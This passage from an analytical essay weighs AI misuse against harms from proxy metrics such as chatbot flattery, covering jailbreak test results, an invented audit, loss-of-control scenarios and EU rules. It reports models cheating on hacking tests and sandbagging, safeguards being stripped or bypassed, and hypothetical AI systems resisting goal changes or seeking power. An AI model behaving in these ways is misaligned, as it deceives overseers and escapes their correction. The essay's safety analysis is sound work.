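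Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues (2025) make a broader objection in *Risk of What?*. They work in system safety, a branch of engineering that developed in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Its practitioners identify possible harms, estimate how likely and severe each one is, and judge whether the risk is acceptable. Fearnley and colleagues argue that these methods can't handle systemic harms, meaning broad damage to communities, social structures or ecosystems. Such harms develop slowly and indirectly, and they depend on politics, culture and the economy as well as on the AI system, so an engineer can't find them by examining a model's outputs.

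They also worry that including systemic harms would stretch the word "safety" to cover almost everything people value. They cite the journalist Reed Albergotti, who compares this to asking America's workplace safety agency to prevent discrimination and retain laid-off workers as well as prevent injuries.

How serious this second worry is depends on what "safety" already means. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) notes that people in the field often define it as mainly or only about catastrophes. By that definition, the scam on the grandparents is no more a safety problem than the restaurant advice, so the definition can't justify giving ordinary misuse priority over ordinary flattery. Safety engineers have also widened their own definition. Fearnley and colleagues note that it now includes damage to the environment, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for advanced AI,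 adds that it increasingly includes some psychological harm.

As a compromise, Fearnley and colleagues propose adding psychological harm to the physical harms that safety engineers already assess. They define it as emotional or mental suffering or distress, from brief frustration to serious illness. The definition is broad, but a system that sometimes frustrates people could still count as safe if the risk was acceptable. They point out that psychologists already have ways of measuring distress and that lawmakers have begun to treat psychological harm from social media as a safety matter. One source of harm they discuss is manipulation by systems that maximise engagement.

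They use a bow-tie diagram to show how an engineer might assess such harm. An undesired event goes in the middle, with its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. The engineer then adds barriers between the causes and the event that could prevent it, and barriers between the event and its consequences that could limit the damage. The table gives examples from their diagram and applies the same method to the restaurant chatbot.

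| Part of the diagram | Fearnley and colleagues' example | The restaurant chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Developers monitor the system too little | Training rewards answers that users like |
| Preventive barrier | More adversarial testing | A test for flattery before release |
| Undesired event | A chatbot produces abusive or harmful content | The chatbot endorses a bad plan |
| Barrier that limits damage | Limits on how much people can use the chatbot | Advice to consult someone independent before investing |
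| Consequence | Minor or major psychological harm | The user loses her savings |

More detailed diagrams also include conditions that could make a barrier fail. For the chatbot, one such condition would be that a manager's bonus depends on user ratings, which would give the manager a reason to weaken the test. Fearnley and colleagues suggest prioritising measures of psychological safety over measures of engagement as another preventive barrier. That could help, although a measure of psychological safety is also a proxy.

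The compromise would cover a companion app that made its users lonelier. It would miss most of the harm in the restaurant case, because the woman's main loss was financial. It would also leave out the health-care score, because Fearnley and colleagues list racial bias in access to health care among the systemic harms. Yet researchers have measured and corrected the bias in that score more successfully than any other metric-driven harm. A harm's being systemic in Fearnley and colleagues' sense is therefore a poor guide to whether anyone can measure or reduce it.

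### How well the premises about misuse hold

A threat model describes an adversary, but a chatbot usually can't tell whether it is talking to one. In October 2026, the London group Tech against Terrorism reported how 134 models had responded to 627 requests that a terrorist planning an attack might make. According to The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026), 132 of the models gave at least some useful help. Users who said they were terrorists got usable answers just under 2% of the time, while users who gave a respectable purpose got them 16.9% of the time. The stated purpose seemed to affect the models' answers more than the request did. Tech against Terrorism has an interest in this result because it is developing tests that it wants governments to support. Still, the result shows that a refusal may reveal little about who is asking.

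The premise about testing is better supported, partly because people agree on which answers are wrong. *Toward a safer future* (2026), an announcement from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, introduces an index that scores models on refusing harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. The index starts with harms that almost everyone condemns, such as help with weapons. The company left out manipulation and bias because the right response to them is a matter of judgement. It also postponed sycophancy and dark patterns, which are designs that trick or pressure users. This supports the claim that misuse is easier to test for, though it also helps explain why metric-driven harm has fewer tests.

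Even agreed tests can mismeasure a model's abilities. In July 2026, The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* described a UK AI Security Institute study that tested the hacking skill of five leading models. Each model broke the rules in some runs, at rates ranging from 7.8% to 14.1%. A test score is a proxy for how dangerous a model is, and the models sometimes raised it in ways the testers had not intended. This would make a model look more capable than it is, which is safer than underestimating it because the developer would add safeguards that the model might not need.

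The UK AI Security Institute found that models can sometimes deliberately do badly on a test when someone instructs them to, but as of December 2025 it had no evidence of models trying this on their own.

Safeguards against misuse have improved considerably, but the Institute still found weaknesses in every system it tested. When it compared two models released six months apart, experts needed 40 times as much effort to get past the newer model's safeguards for some kinds of malicious request. Computer Weekly reports that the time the Institute's testers needed to find a general way round a model's safeguards rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models.

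Protection also varies greatly between companies. In July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI tested four leading models with 1,500 attacks each, all built from publicly known techniques. The attacks covered weapons, explosives and hacking. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports that FAR.AI found no general way past the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol in a search costing more than $14,200, but found one for each of the other two models for less than $300. FAR.AI describes its test as a minimum standard, so passing it does not prove that a model is secure. But the results show that some developers could protect their models much better with existing methods.

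### When the developer no longer controls the model

A developer's control over access depends on users going through its own service. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and anyone can download them and run the model on their own computer. The developer can't monitor these users' conversations or close their accounts. It also can't recall copies already downloaded, so it can't withdraw a version as OpenAI did when it returned to an earlier GPT-4o.

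Users can also modify an open-weight model to remove its refusal training. The National reports that all 13 modified models in Tech against Terrorism's test failed. Artificial Analysis tests open-weight models without the separate filters a company might run alongside them, because a motivated attacker could run them that way.

According to the UK AI Security Institute, the most capable open models were four to eight months behind the most capable closed ones at the end of 2025. If that gap persists, restrictions on a closed model will delay access to a new capability by less than a year, unless developers of open models also withhold it. The delay may still be valuable, for example if software companies use it to find and repair weaknesses before attackers exploit them. Tech against Terrorism recommends filtering dangerous material out of training data, testing before release how easily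 users can remove a model's safeguards, and keeping modified copies out of app stores and search results.

Safeguards on the model may do little against some misuse, even when the developer controls access. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that whether an output is harmful often depends on things the model can't see. A fraudulent email may contain the same text as an honest one, with the danger in the link or attachment. A model would sometimes help a fraudster unless it refused to write any persuasive email, which would make it useless to honest businesses. They conclude that defences against misuse have to be mainly outside the model, such as email filters.

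Their argument weakens the claim that the developer is best placed to act, but it does not show that misuse is hard to reduce. A bank that delays unusual payments can stop the grandparent scam without knowing who wrote the messages. The claim about developers is strongest for rare expertise that few honest users need, such as help with biological weapons, and weakest for fraud, which needs little more than fluent writing. The best-developed safeguards do least to prevent fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, which make up most of the malicious use recorded in the AI Incident Database.

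Narayanan and Kapoor's point applies to metric-driven harm too. Warm encouragement may help someone nervous about a sensible job application and hurt someone about to invest her savings in a failing restaurant. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* recommends setting acceptable risk levels separately for each application. A company might therefore let its chatbot be more encouraging about poetry than about money.

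### Ways to correct a metric

Developers have no standard procedure for metric-driven harm as complete as the one for misuse, but they already have methods for most of the steps one would need. The UK AI Security Institute runs randomised trials to measure whether people become emotionally dependent on AI.

A long-term holdout group can help detect harm that builds up slowly. The company randomly chooses some users to keep the old version of a product for several months while everyone else gets the updates, then compares the two groups. Suppose its ordinary A/B tests can detect a fall in satisfaction only if it is at least one point on a scale of 100. If the company releases ten updates that each lower satisfaction by 0.3 points, every update will pass its own test, but the holdout group will end up three points more satisfied than other users. The comparison would be misleading if the company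 surveyed only people who still used the product, since the least satisfied may have left. The comparison also can't detect harm that spreads to both groups, such as angrier posts in everyone's feeds.

A chatbot's maker could survey people about outcomes as well as satisfaction, asking them three months later whether they had followed its advice and whether they would do so again. Memory is unreliable, and people may blame the chatbot for bad luck, but luck should affect randomly assigned groups about equally.

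When a better measure of the goal exists, a company can train the system to predict that measure instead, as happened with the health-care score. A chatbot's maker could replace some user ratings with the judgements of financial advisers or doctors who don't know what the user wants to hear. Expert judgements cost more to collect than user ratings, and experts can be wrong too.

Several reward signals can help if each measures something the others omit. How a company combines them also matters. OpenAI found that its new signal had helped weaken the one that had been limiting flattery. If a company adds up scores for approval and accuracy, a ten-point gain in approval will outweigh a four-point loss in accuracy. If it sets a minimum accuracy score instead, higher approval can't make up for falling below it.

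Whichever method a company uses, a launch-blocking evaluation can make the results count.

### An audit from metric to release

Suppose the maker of the restaurant chatbot has an update that raises the share of answers with a thumbs-up from 70% to 74%. All the figures in this example are invented.

The auditors first write down the metric, which is the thumbs-up, and its goal, which is advice that users will still be glad of later. They then ask what could raise ratings without improving advice, and flattery is an obvious candidate. This exercise serves as a threat model, although the threat comes from the company's own training.

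Next they need a test, so they collect 400 seriously flawed plans and 400 sound ones, and have financial advisers check which are which. The chatbot assesses each plan twice, once as the user's own idea and once as a stranger's. If it endorses more flawed plans when they belong to the user, the difference measures flattery. A model that just has poor judgement would endorse flawed plans equally often in both versions. The test includes sound plans because a chatbot that condemned everything would otherwise get a perfect score, just as a model that refused everything would if Artificial Analysis counted only refusals.

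Before seeing any results, the company sets two conditions for release. The flattery gap must be no more than 5 percentage points, and the chatbot must endorse at least 80% of the sound plans. The auditors also test a second version of the update, trained the same way but without user ratings.

| | Current model | Update | Update without ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a thumbs-up | 70% | 74% | 71% |
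| Bad plans endorsed, if a stranger's | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Bad plans endorsed, if the user's own | 15% | 27% | 16% |
| Flattery gap | 3 points | 15 points | 4 points |
| Sound plans endorsed | 84% | 88% | 85% |

The update wins the A/B test but fails the audit, so the company holds it back. The last column shows that the ratings caused most of the flattery and most of the gain in approval. The version without ratings meets both conditions.

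An average can hide harm to a few vulnerable users, as in Williams and colleagues' experiment. The auditors therefore repeat the test with conversations in which the user seems lonely or dependent on the chatbot, and apply the same limit to those results separately.

The company then releases the version without ratings to a small random group. After three months, it surveys 2,000 people in that group and 2,000 who kept the current model, including people who have stopped using the chatbot. It finds that 10% of those with the current model and 10.5% of those with the new one regretted a decision based on the chatbot's advice. That difference could easily be chance, whereas 13% with the new model would probably have been too large a difference to be chance. The company releases the new version more widely, keeps a holdout group, and commits to going back if regret later rises by more than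 2 points.

One weakness is that somebody still had to choose the limit of 5 points, and a different company might choose 2 or 10. Developers face a similar choice when they decide how much uplift is significant. If engineers trained the chatbot on the same 800 plans, it could also learn to pass the test without becoming more honest, so the auditors should keep some plans secret and replace them regularly.

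This audit would have been harder to design for a news feed, because it is easier for experts to identify a bad investment than to say how much anger a feed should provoke. The audit would also do little about harm that takes years to appear. Metric-driven harm is easiest to reduce when someone can measure the outcome separately, within a reasonable time, and trace it to a choice the company made.

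### What one company can fix alone

The chatbot's maker gave up 3 percentage points of approval to reduce flattery. Whether it can sustain that loss depends partly on its rivals. Suppose two companies have 50 million users each. If only one stopped flattering people, it would lose 5 million users to the other, but if both stopped, neither would lose any. Each company does better by flattering, whatever the other does, even though users would be better off if both stopped. An industry agreement or a rule covering both companies could solve this problem, but an audit at one company could not.

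Competition does not prevent every correction. A health system has good reason to prefer a score that identifies sicker patients, so a developer that corrects its label may have a better product to sell. Correcting a feed may also put a platform at little disadvantage, as Piccardi and colleagues' experiment with hostile posts suggested. Flattery is probably harder to give up, because users tend to prefer it.

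One way to tell the two kinds of case apart is to ask what would happen if only one company changed. If its users would be better off, the company can fix at least part of the harm. If they would move to a rival that hadn't changed, the remaining harm is structural in Shah and colleagues' sense, and their reason for leaving out such risks applies.

Misuse has the same problem, probably to a greater degree. FAR.AI points out that an attacker who is refused by one model can try another. Attackers have a strong reason to look for the least protected model, and they may need only one. By contrast, few people look for a chatbot that will flatter them into a bad investment. Most will use the one they already have, so a company that corrects its metric can protect many of its own users even if no other company does the same.

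## Whether misuse is more urgent

Misuse is not always easier to reduce than metric-driven harm. The other main argument for dealing with it first is that it is more urgent. People who say this may mean any of four things:

- Expected harm: the amount of harm multiplied by its probability, usually per year.
- Worst case: how bad the harm could be if everything went wrong.
- Speed of onset: how soon the harm could arrive, and how much warning people would get.
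- Irreversibility: whether people could repair the damage or change course afterwards.

Two people can both be right about the facts and still disagree about whether to start with misuse, because one is considering the worst case and the other expected harm. One might put misuse first because an engineered virus could kill millions, while the other replies that far more people talk to flattering chatbots than try to build weapons.

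### Equal expected harm, very different risks

Suppose there is a 0.1% chance each year of an AI-assisted attack that kills one million people. Suppose also that a chatbot has 500 million users and fatally harms one in 500,000 of them each year by agreeing with them when it should not. These numbers are invented.

Attack: 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 expected deaths a year

Chatbot: 500,000,000 ÷ 500,000 = 1,000 expected deaths a year

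The two are equally urgent by expected harm alone. The table compares them in other ways, assuming the chatbot harms each user independently. The standard deviation shows how much the number of deaths in a year typically differs from the average.

| | Attack | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths a year | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Standard deviation of yearly deaths | about 31,600 | about 32 |
| Most likely number of deaths in ten years | 0 | about 10,000 |
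| Chance that nobody dies in ten years | 99% | practically none |

After ten years, a record of deaths would probably show 10,000 from the chatbot and none from attacks. Anyone who set priorities by that record would ignore attacks, although they were just as dangerous on average.

People could fix the chatbot after the first deaths, but only if somebody noticed that it was causing them. If about 4 million of its users die each year from all causes, another 1,000 a year would not stand out in the total. A company that looked for the pattern, found it after three years and fixed the chatbot would limit the deaths to about 3,000. Defenders would have no such chance with the attack, so they have to rely on threat models and tests.

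Expected harm can also change quickly. If the chance of an attack doubled every year, from 0.1% in the first year to 1.6% in the fifth, the expected deaths over five years would be 31,000, compared with 5,000 from an unchanged chatbot. This is a good reason to monitor models' growing capabilities, even while few people have used them for serious attacks.

In practice, though, the misuse estimate would be less reliable. Researchers could in principle measure how often a chatbot harms its users, but they can only guess at the chance of an unprecedented attack. If that guess were wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the expected deaths could be anywhere from 100 to 10,000 a year.

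Some people would still prevent the attack first if the expected deaths were equal. One possible reason is that a million deaths at once could overwhelm hospitals and governments, and so cause many more. But in that case the estimate of one million was too low, and the attack's expected harm is greater.

### The evidence on dangerous misuse

Ordinary misuse of AI already does harm. Bengio and colleagues report that the use of AI for scams, fraud, blackmail and non-consensual intimate images is well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe it is remain limited. Nobody has measured the total harm from optimising metrics either, so it is unproven that misuse does more expected harm today.

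The argument for urgency is stronger for rare, severe attacks, because they may not require much more progress in AI. *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, points out that an expert with bad intentions could develop a new biological weapon using a model that was powerful only in biology. Similarly, a model that was powerful only in hacking could be used for large-scale cyberattacks. Some other catastrophes, such as losing control of an AI system, would probably require far more general abilities.

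There is evidence both that AI can help with hacking and that attackers are using it. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, according to Bengio and colleagues. Security analyses by AI companies indicate that criminals and groups associated with states are using AI in their operations. However, competitions and attacks on practice networks test what a model can do and do not measure how much damage attackers will do to organisations that are defending themselves. Defenders can also use AI to find and repair flaws, and Bengio and colleagues say it is uncertain which side will benefit more.

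The evidence on biological weapons is mostly about what models can do. They can describe dangerous pathogens and give expert-level laboratory instructions. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out, through testing, that the models would help novices make such weapons. These safeguards were precautions and do not establish that the models would provide that help. The tests also could not show whether a novice would overcome practical obstacles, such as obtaining materials and handling them correctly.

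The UK AI Security Institute found that AI greatly improved non-experts' chances of writing feasible instructions for recovering a virus, but its study did not test those obstacles either. A randomised trial published in 2026 came closer to testing them. In that trial, 153 novices worked in a biology laboratory, some with help from AI and some without, and researchers found no significant difference between the groups on the main outcome.

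This is only partly reassuring. Suppose the researchers had split the 153 novices evenly, and about 10% of those without AI and 20% of those with it had succeeded. AI would have doubled the success rate, but the trial would have been too small for the difference to be statistically significant. The trial also can't show how much AI would help a trained biologist, like the one in Transformer's example.

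Both kinds of evidence go out of date quickly. The trial used models from mid-2025, and Bengio and colleagues considered only evidence published before December 2025, so both may understate what current models can do. Bengio and colleagues also say that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so tests could miss dangerous abilities.

There are therefore strong reasons to treat misuse as urgent: its worst case is severe, and the harm could begin quickly. A successful biological attack could also be irreversible, since nobody can recall a virus once it is spreading.

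### How proxy metrics could lead to a loss of control

Metric-driven harm does not seem to have a comparable worst case. A chatbot that flatters its users, for example, is unlikely to kill a million people in a month. The best-known argument that such harm could still become catastrophic is in *What failure looks like* (2019), an online essay by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano.

He begins by arguing that machine learning helps much more with persuading people than with advising them. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and keep whatever works, which machine learning is very good at. Someone who wants to help Bob decide whether Alice would create the society he wants can't learn how to do so by trial and error, because no quick result shows which advice was good.

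Christiano describes how this difference could gradually cost people control of their future:

1. AI makes it much easier to pursue goals that people can measure quickly, but gives less help with other goals.
2. Companies and governments give AI systems more and more decisions, including in business, policing and lawmaking, and judge the systems by proxies.
3. The proxies diverge from what people want. Companies raise profits by manipulating customers, for example, and police forces make people feel safe by hiding their own failures.
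4. For a while, people notice the problems and improve the proxies. Eventually this work becomes too complex for people, so they automate it, and the systems that do it pursue proxies too.
5. Larger reforms fail because millions of systems, each pursuing its own simple goal, work against them.
6. People permanently lose any real ability to influence where society is going.

There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone badly wrong. People would be getting richer, at least for a while, and their measures of progress would be rising. Christiano calls this outcome "going out with a whimper".

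In the same essay, he describes a more violent outcome. Training keeps whatever behaviour scores well, and a system that pursued influence for its own sake would have a reason to score well, because people give more influence to systems that do. Once such systems had enough influence, they could stop cooperating, perhaps during a war or a major cyberattack, when people were least able to recover. This would be misalignment rather than metric-driven harm, because the systems would raise the metric only while it was useful to them.

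The two outcomes are closely connected, however. Christiano later explained that he regards the catastrophic version of the gradual outcome as a form of misaligned power-seeking, which he thinks is the main way the loss of control would become permanent. If he is right, a bad metric can do great harm without AI systems that seek power, but that harm is less likely to be permanent. Laboratories that work on misaligned systems would then already be working on the last part of the problem, though not necessarily on the earlier parts.

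Christiano was describing what failure would look like, not predicting it. In the discussion under the essay, he said that in his median outcome people solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

### Why people might not change course

The weakest part of the argument may be the claim that reforms will fail. If everyone's lives depended on faulty proxies, people would have a strong reason to replace them. Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, suggests five reasons why they might not succeed:

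- Competition. A police chief might know that an algorithm was unfair to some groups but keep it because it was cheap and helped the department meet its crime targets. A department that gave it up alone would look worse than the others.
- Regulatory capture. Companies that profit from a proxy can lobby against rules that would restrict it. Clarke notes that Facebook spent $17 million on lobbying the US government in 2019.
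- Ambiguity. People who think that things are going well can point to rising figures, while people who disagree may have only a vague feeling that life could be better.
- Dependency. If AI did most of the work of doctors and lawyers, societies might close the schools that trained people for those jobs, and would then find it very hard to manage without AI.
- Opposition from the systems themselves. An AI police service that had to minimise complaints might give better protection to people who did not complain. A more general system might try to stop people from changing its goal.

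The first four can delay a reform, and the fifth could help make the delay permanent. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who commented on Clarke's essay and later led the work on Google DeepMind's four areas, considered dependency and opposition the main reasons to expect a permanent loss of control.

He also questioned the police example. If a biased algorithm reduced crime and saved money, and the alternative was more crime, higher costs and human bias, he argued, it would not be obvious which option people should choose. Clarke accepted this but added that choosing the algorithm could set a precedent, which might do more harm later, when such systems were more powerful.

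Clarke looks for these mechanisms in history. Climate change shows how competition, lobbying and uncertainty can delay action until some of the damage is irreversible. Farming may have made life worse for most people for thousands of years, because of disease, hard labour and a poorer diet. But farming communities grew larger and displaced hunter-gatherers, and after a few generations the farmers could no longer have fed themselves by hunting and gathering.

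Clarke's closest comparison is the colonisation of New Zealand. In 1769 the Māori were the only people living there. Trade with the British made them better off at first, and each tribe needed guns because its rivals were buying them. By 1872 the British had taken much of the Māori's land and influence through purchases at very low prices, broken agreements, confiscation and war.

The Māori case shows that a group can lose control through a series of choices that each seemed sensible. It is weaker evidence about metrics, because the Māori lost their land to other people who wanted it. That is more like Christiano's account of systems that seek influence than his account of systems that optimise for clicks or profit.

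Clarke also chose cases where the mechanisms had worked, and he suggests looking for cases where they had failed. The ozone layer may be one. Companies made money from the chemicals that damaged it, and scientists were still uncertain about some of the effects, but in 1987 governments agreed to reduce their use. People had substitutes and did not depend on those chemicals, which suggests that dependency may matter more than lobbying or doubt.

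### The historical objection and the replies

In late 2019, the forum user grue_slinky raised three objections in *Critiquing "What failure looks like"*. One concerns George Dantzig, a mathematician who in the late 1940s invented an efficient method for solving a large class of optimisation problems. Dantzig used it to plan his diet and told his wife to feed him whatever was in the computer's plan. The first plan included 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the list, and the next plan included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts, he went back to an ordinary diet.

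According to grue_slinky, people usually apply a new method as widely as they can, notice where it doesn't work, and stop using it there. For example, computers did not make people forget about love or justice, even though neither could be calculated.

One reply was that Dantzig's computer only made recommendations, so he could read the menu and reject it. Christiano, by contrast, imagines systems that act with some independence, so people may not notice a mistake until it has done harm. Another reply was that there is no precedent for machines running more than 90% of an economy, which is roughly what the argument assumes.

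Both replies seem reasonable, but they make the argument less relevant to current products. People can still ignore a chatbot's advice, and they still do most of the world's work. The vinegar was also easy to notice because it was absurd. Someone planning a diet by computer might not notice that the plan was slightly short of one vitamin, and harm from flattery or a feed is more like that small shortage.

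grue_slinky's second objection was that if the process were real, people should already have seen signs of it, because machine learning was in wide use by 2019. Commenters answered with two examples: unfair algorithms, and Stuart Russell's claim that social media algorithms make people more extreme so that their clicks are easier to predict. The first example has held up well. The health-care score is a clear case of a proxy that diverged from its goal, and OpenAI's withdrawn chatbot update has since provided another. The second has not held up as well. Experiments on feeds have found some effects on political attitudes, but they have not shown that algorithms deliberately make users more extreme in order to predict them.

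Even the good examples partly support grue_slinky, because with both the score and the update, as with Dantzig's diet, people noticed that the result was wrong and found a way to correct it. Feeds are a better example for Christiano, since platforms still rank posts mainly by engagement although researchers have known for years that this has faults.

The third objection was that one could invent a story of disaster from any weakness of machine learning, and nobody had explained why measurability mattered more than the others. Machine learning was also bad at working out causes, and it worked best with huge amounts of data. A country's economic output, for instance, is easy to measure, but a few hundred measurements are too few to train a large model.

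A commenter replied that developers would probably overcome the other weaknesses in time, but that the problem most likely to remain was getting systems to do what people mean rather than what they measure. The reply is plausible because a more capable system can learn from less data, but somebody still has to tell it what counts as success. However, more capable systems might learn what people mean from ordinary instructions, as human employees usually do. Christiano agrees that this might happen and that it would be one way to solve the problem.

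A related objection is that AI could strengthen human judgement as well as weaken it. Someone with an honest and capable assistant could check a company's claims or question a police force's statistics. A commenter on Christiano's essay argued that people with fairly trustworthy AI would immediately use it to build better systems and to reverse problems such as manipulation for clicks. On that view, a long, slow decline is unlikely, because people would either correct the problem early or lose control almost completely.

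### How bad the gradual outcome would be

People convinced by Christiano's argument do not always imagine the same future. One commenter on grue_slinky's objections had pictured a world in which everyone alive led a great life but had little control over what happened later. He mentioned this to about six other people interested in AI safety, and all of them had imagined everyday life getting worse.

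Clarke lists several possibilities. People might slowly die out, as insects do when others change their surroundings without thinking about them. They might live long, healthy lives but spend them in addictive virtual worlds. Or they might live better than people do today but have only a small share of the influence over the future. Clarke thinks Christiano meant something like the last, but is not sure why it would be the most likely.

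Measured in deaths, a future in which people live good lives but have little influence could be less harmful than a single terrorist attack. It would be considered a catastrophe mainly by people who think it very important that humans decide how the distant future goes. Anyone comparing its urgency with that of an engineered pandemic therefore has to decide how much human control over the future matters, and more data about chatbots won't settle that.

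Evidence from existing institutions does not settle the question either. Clarke cites CompStat, a system that American police departments use to track crime and officers' activity. It seems to have helped at first, but because officers' promotions depended on the figures, some of them began to misreport crimes. In one year, reported crime in New York was down by 80%, while officers in interviews put the fall at about 40%. Universities also judge researchers by how much they publish, which does some damage, but important research continues. Police departments and universities both optimise a faulty proxy, and neither has collapsed. But Clarke points out that human institutions have protections that AI systems might lack, such as common sense and the ability to catch people who falsify the figures.

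### Losing influence when every system works

Christiano's argument starts with systems that pursue the wrong measures. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control even if no single AI system seized power. They point out that economies, governments and cultures have served people partly because they needed people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI could replace people in most of these roles, institutions would have less reason to look after them.

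Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on wages. A general strike would soon leave it short of money, so it has to take workers seriously. If AI did most of the work and wage taxes provided only 5% of revenue, the same strike would hardly affect the budget. Workers could still vote, but they would have lost one way of defending that right. Changes in one area could also speed up changes in another. For example, companies that no longer need many workers could use their wealth to influence the law.

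Proxy metrics can make gradual disempowerment worse. Economic output has been a useful, if imperfect, guide to how well people live, partly because people earned much of the income from producing it. If machines produced nearly everything, output could keep growing while most people became poorer, and a government that pursued growth would still be meeting its target. But much of the problem would remain even if every metric were perfect, as it would for the writers who lost work to chatbots. Gradual disempowerment is therefore largely a structural risk, and a developer could not prevent it just by testing for flattery.

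It is also not inevitable, because governments could tax the owners of AI and share the money, and voters could insist on this while they still had enough influence. The early evidence on jobs is limited. Bengio and colleagues found no effect on overall employment, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as writing.

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), Atoosa Kasirzadeh connects present harm with catastrophe in another way. She distinguishes accumulative risks from decisive ones, in which a powerful AI system causes a sudden catastrophe. Accumulative risks arise when smaller harms such as manipulation, surveillance, security failures and economic disruption gradually weaken a society until a shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

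The shock could well be an act of misuse. Suppose the attack in the earlier example would kill one million people if most of the public followed health advice, but two million if years of misleading feeds and flattering chatbots had destroyed their trust in it. With a 0.1% chance of attack each year, the loss of trust would raise expected deaths from 1,000 to 2,000 a year. In that case, reducing metric-driven harm would also help defend against misuse.

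Almost any harm could help to weaken a society, so the argument doesn't show which harms matter most. Societies have also recovered from wars and epidemics that did far more damage than any AI product has done. To make the claim testable, researchers would have to say what they expect to weaken, how they would measure it and how much weakening would be dangerous.

### Which steps have evidence

Disagreements about these arguments can look larger than they are, because several steps have to go wrong in turn and two people who differ moderately about each step can reach very different conclusions. As an illustration, if there were five uncertain steps and each had a 50% chance of happening given the ones before it, the chance of all five would be about 3%. If each had an 80% chance, it would be about 33%. Other routes to the same outcome would add to the total.

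The early steps of the argument have good evidence. Optimisation can separate a proxy from its goal in theory, in experiments and in commercial products. People are also adopting AI quickly. Bengio and colleagues estimate that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. But much of the argument depends on people handing decisions over to AI, and someone who asks a chatbot for advice has not yet done that.

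Early research suggests that relying on AI tools can weaken critical thinking and lead people to trust a system's answers without checking them enough. These effects could make a bad metric harder to notice, but they are much less severe than a dependency so deep that society could not function without AI.

The health-care score and the flattering update have been easier to fix than feeds, but there is no evidence so far that people have lost the ability to correct any of these systems.

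Active resistance by AI systems has the least evidence relative to its importance. Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems they reviewed lacked the abilities needed to escape human control, but that such systems were improving in relevant areas. Agents have since broken into real computer systems during tests, which makes active resistance easier to imagine but does not show that systems trained on proxies will oppose reform across a whole society. No experiment could show in advance that a loss of control would be permanent.

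There is therefore a stronger case for preventing severe misuse soon than for preventing a gradual loss of control soon. A biological attack would require fewer things to go wrong, and people might get no warning. This doesn't make every kind of misuse more urgent than every kind of metric-driven harm. A chatbot that is persuading people to stop taking their medicine is more urgent than a clumsy advertising scam, whatever category each belongs to.

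Slow harm can also require early action. Clarke points out that people may have no time to respond to the first warning of a change that comes too quickly, and may ignore the warnings of one that comes too slowly. He suggests describing the likely warning signs in advance and setting up institutions to respond to them. Some measurements have to begin early, because a company that waits until the harm is obvious may no longer be able to find people for a holdout group.

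## How law and public bodies divide the two

A law can make a company measure a harm before the damage is obvious. Whether it does this for metric-driven harm depends on which harms trigger a duty, who has the duty and what they must do. Lawmakers in the European Union and the United States have mostly written one set of rules for the most capable AI models and another for products that compete for people's attention. The model rules mainly cover weapons, hacking and loss of control, so protection against metric-driven harm comes largely from the product rules.

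### Systemic risk in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on developers whose models carry "systemic risk". Article 3(65) gives this term a narrower meaning than it has in the *International AI Safety Report*. A risk must meet three conditions:

- It is specific to high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.
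- It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches so many people or because of its effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- It can spread at scale along the value chain, which includes the companies that build products on the model.

The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The model's developer must then test it, assess and reduce its systemic risks as the Act defines them, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A company that only builds an app on someone else's model does not normally have these duties.

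Flattery that harmed the mental health of millions of people could easily have a significant impact. It is less clear whether the risk is specific to the most advanced models. In an experiment by Williams and colleagues, a small model learned to manipulate users when doing so earned better ratings from them. A developer could therefore argue that flattery is a problem with chatbots in general. A regulator might reply that a more capable model flatters more convincingly, and that the added danger is specific to advanced models.

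A voluntary Code of Practice gives developers more detail. The European Commission, the EU's executive, released it on 10 July 2025, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Developers can use the Code to demonstrate compliance, although following it is not conclusive proof. The Commission says the Code's safety and security chapter is relevant only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models.

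Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, set out two ways for a risk to qualify for full assessment. A developer first compiles a list of possible risks, drawing on examples in Appendix 1.1 that include public mental health, non-discrimination and democratic processes. It then decides which of them meet the Act's conditions. Four risks in Appendix 1.4 qualify automatically:

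- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control over a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation.

A developer therefore has to consider public mental health but, unlike cyberattacks, can drop it after concluding that the risk is not specific to the most advanced capabilities. Before putting the model on the market, the developer has to describe how the harm from each remaining risk could happen, test the model, estimate the risk and decide whether it is acceptable. If it isn't, the developer has to add protections and assess the risk again. Putting a risk on the compulsory list therefore comes close to requiring a launch-blocking evaluation for it.

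Other parts of the Code also fit misuse better than flattery. Appendix 1.2 lists characteristics that count towards treating a risk as systemic. Some describe a cyberattack well, such as harm that arrives quickly, harm that is hard to reverse and a few people being able to cause disproportionate damage. Flattery fits one of the others, a risk that grows with the number of people a model reaches.

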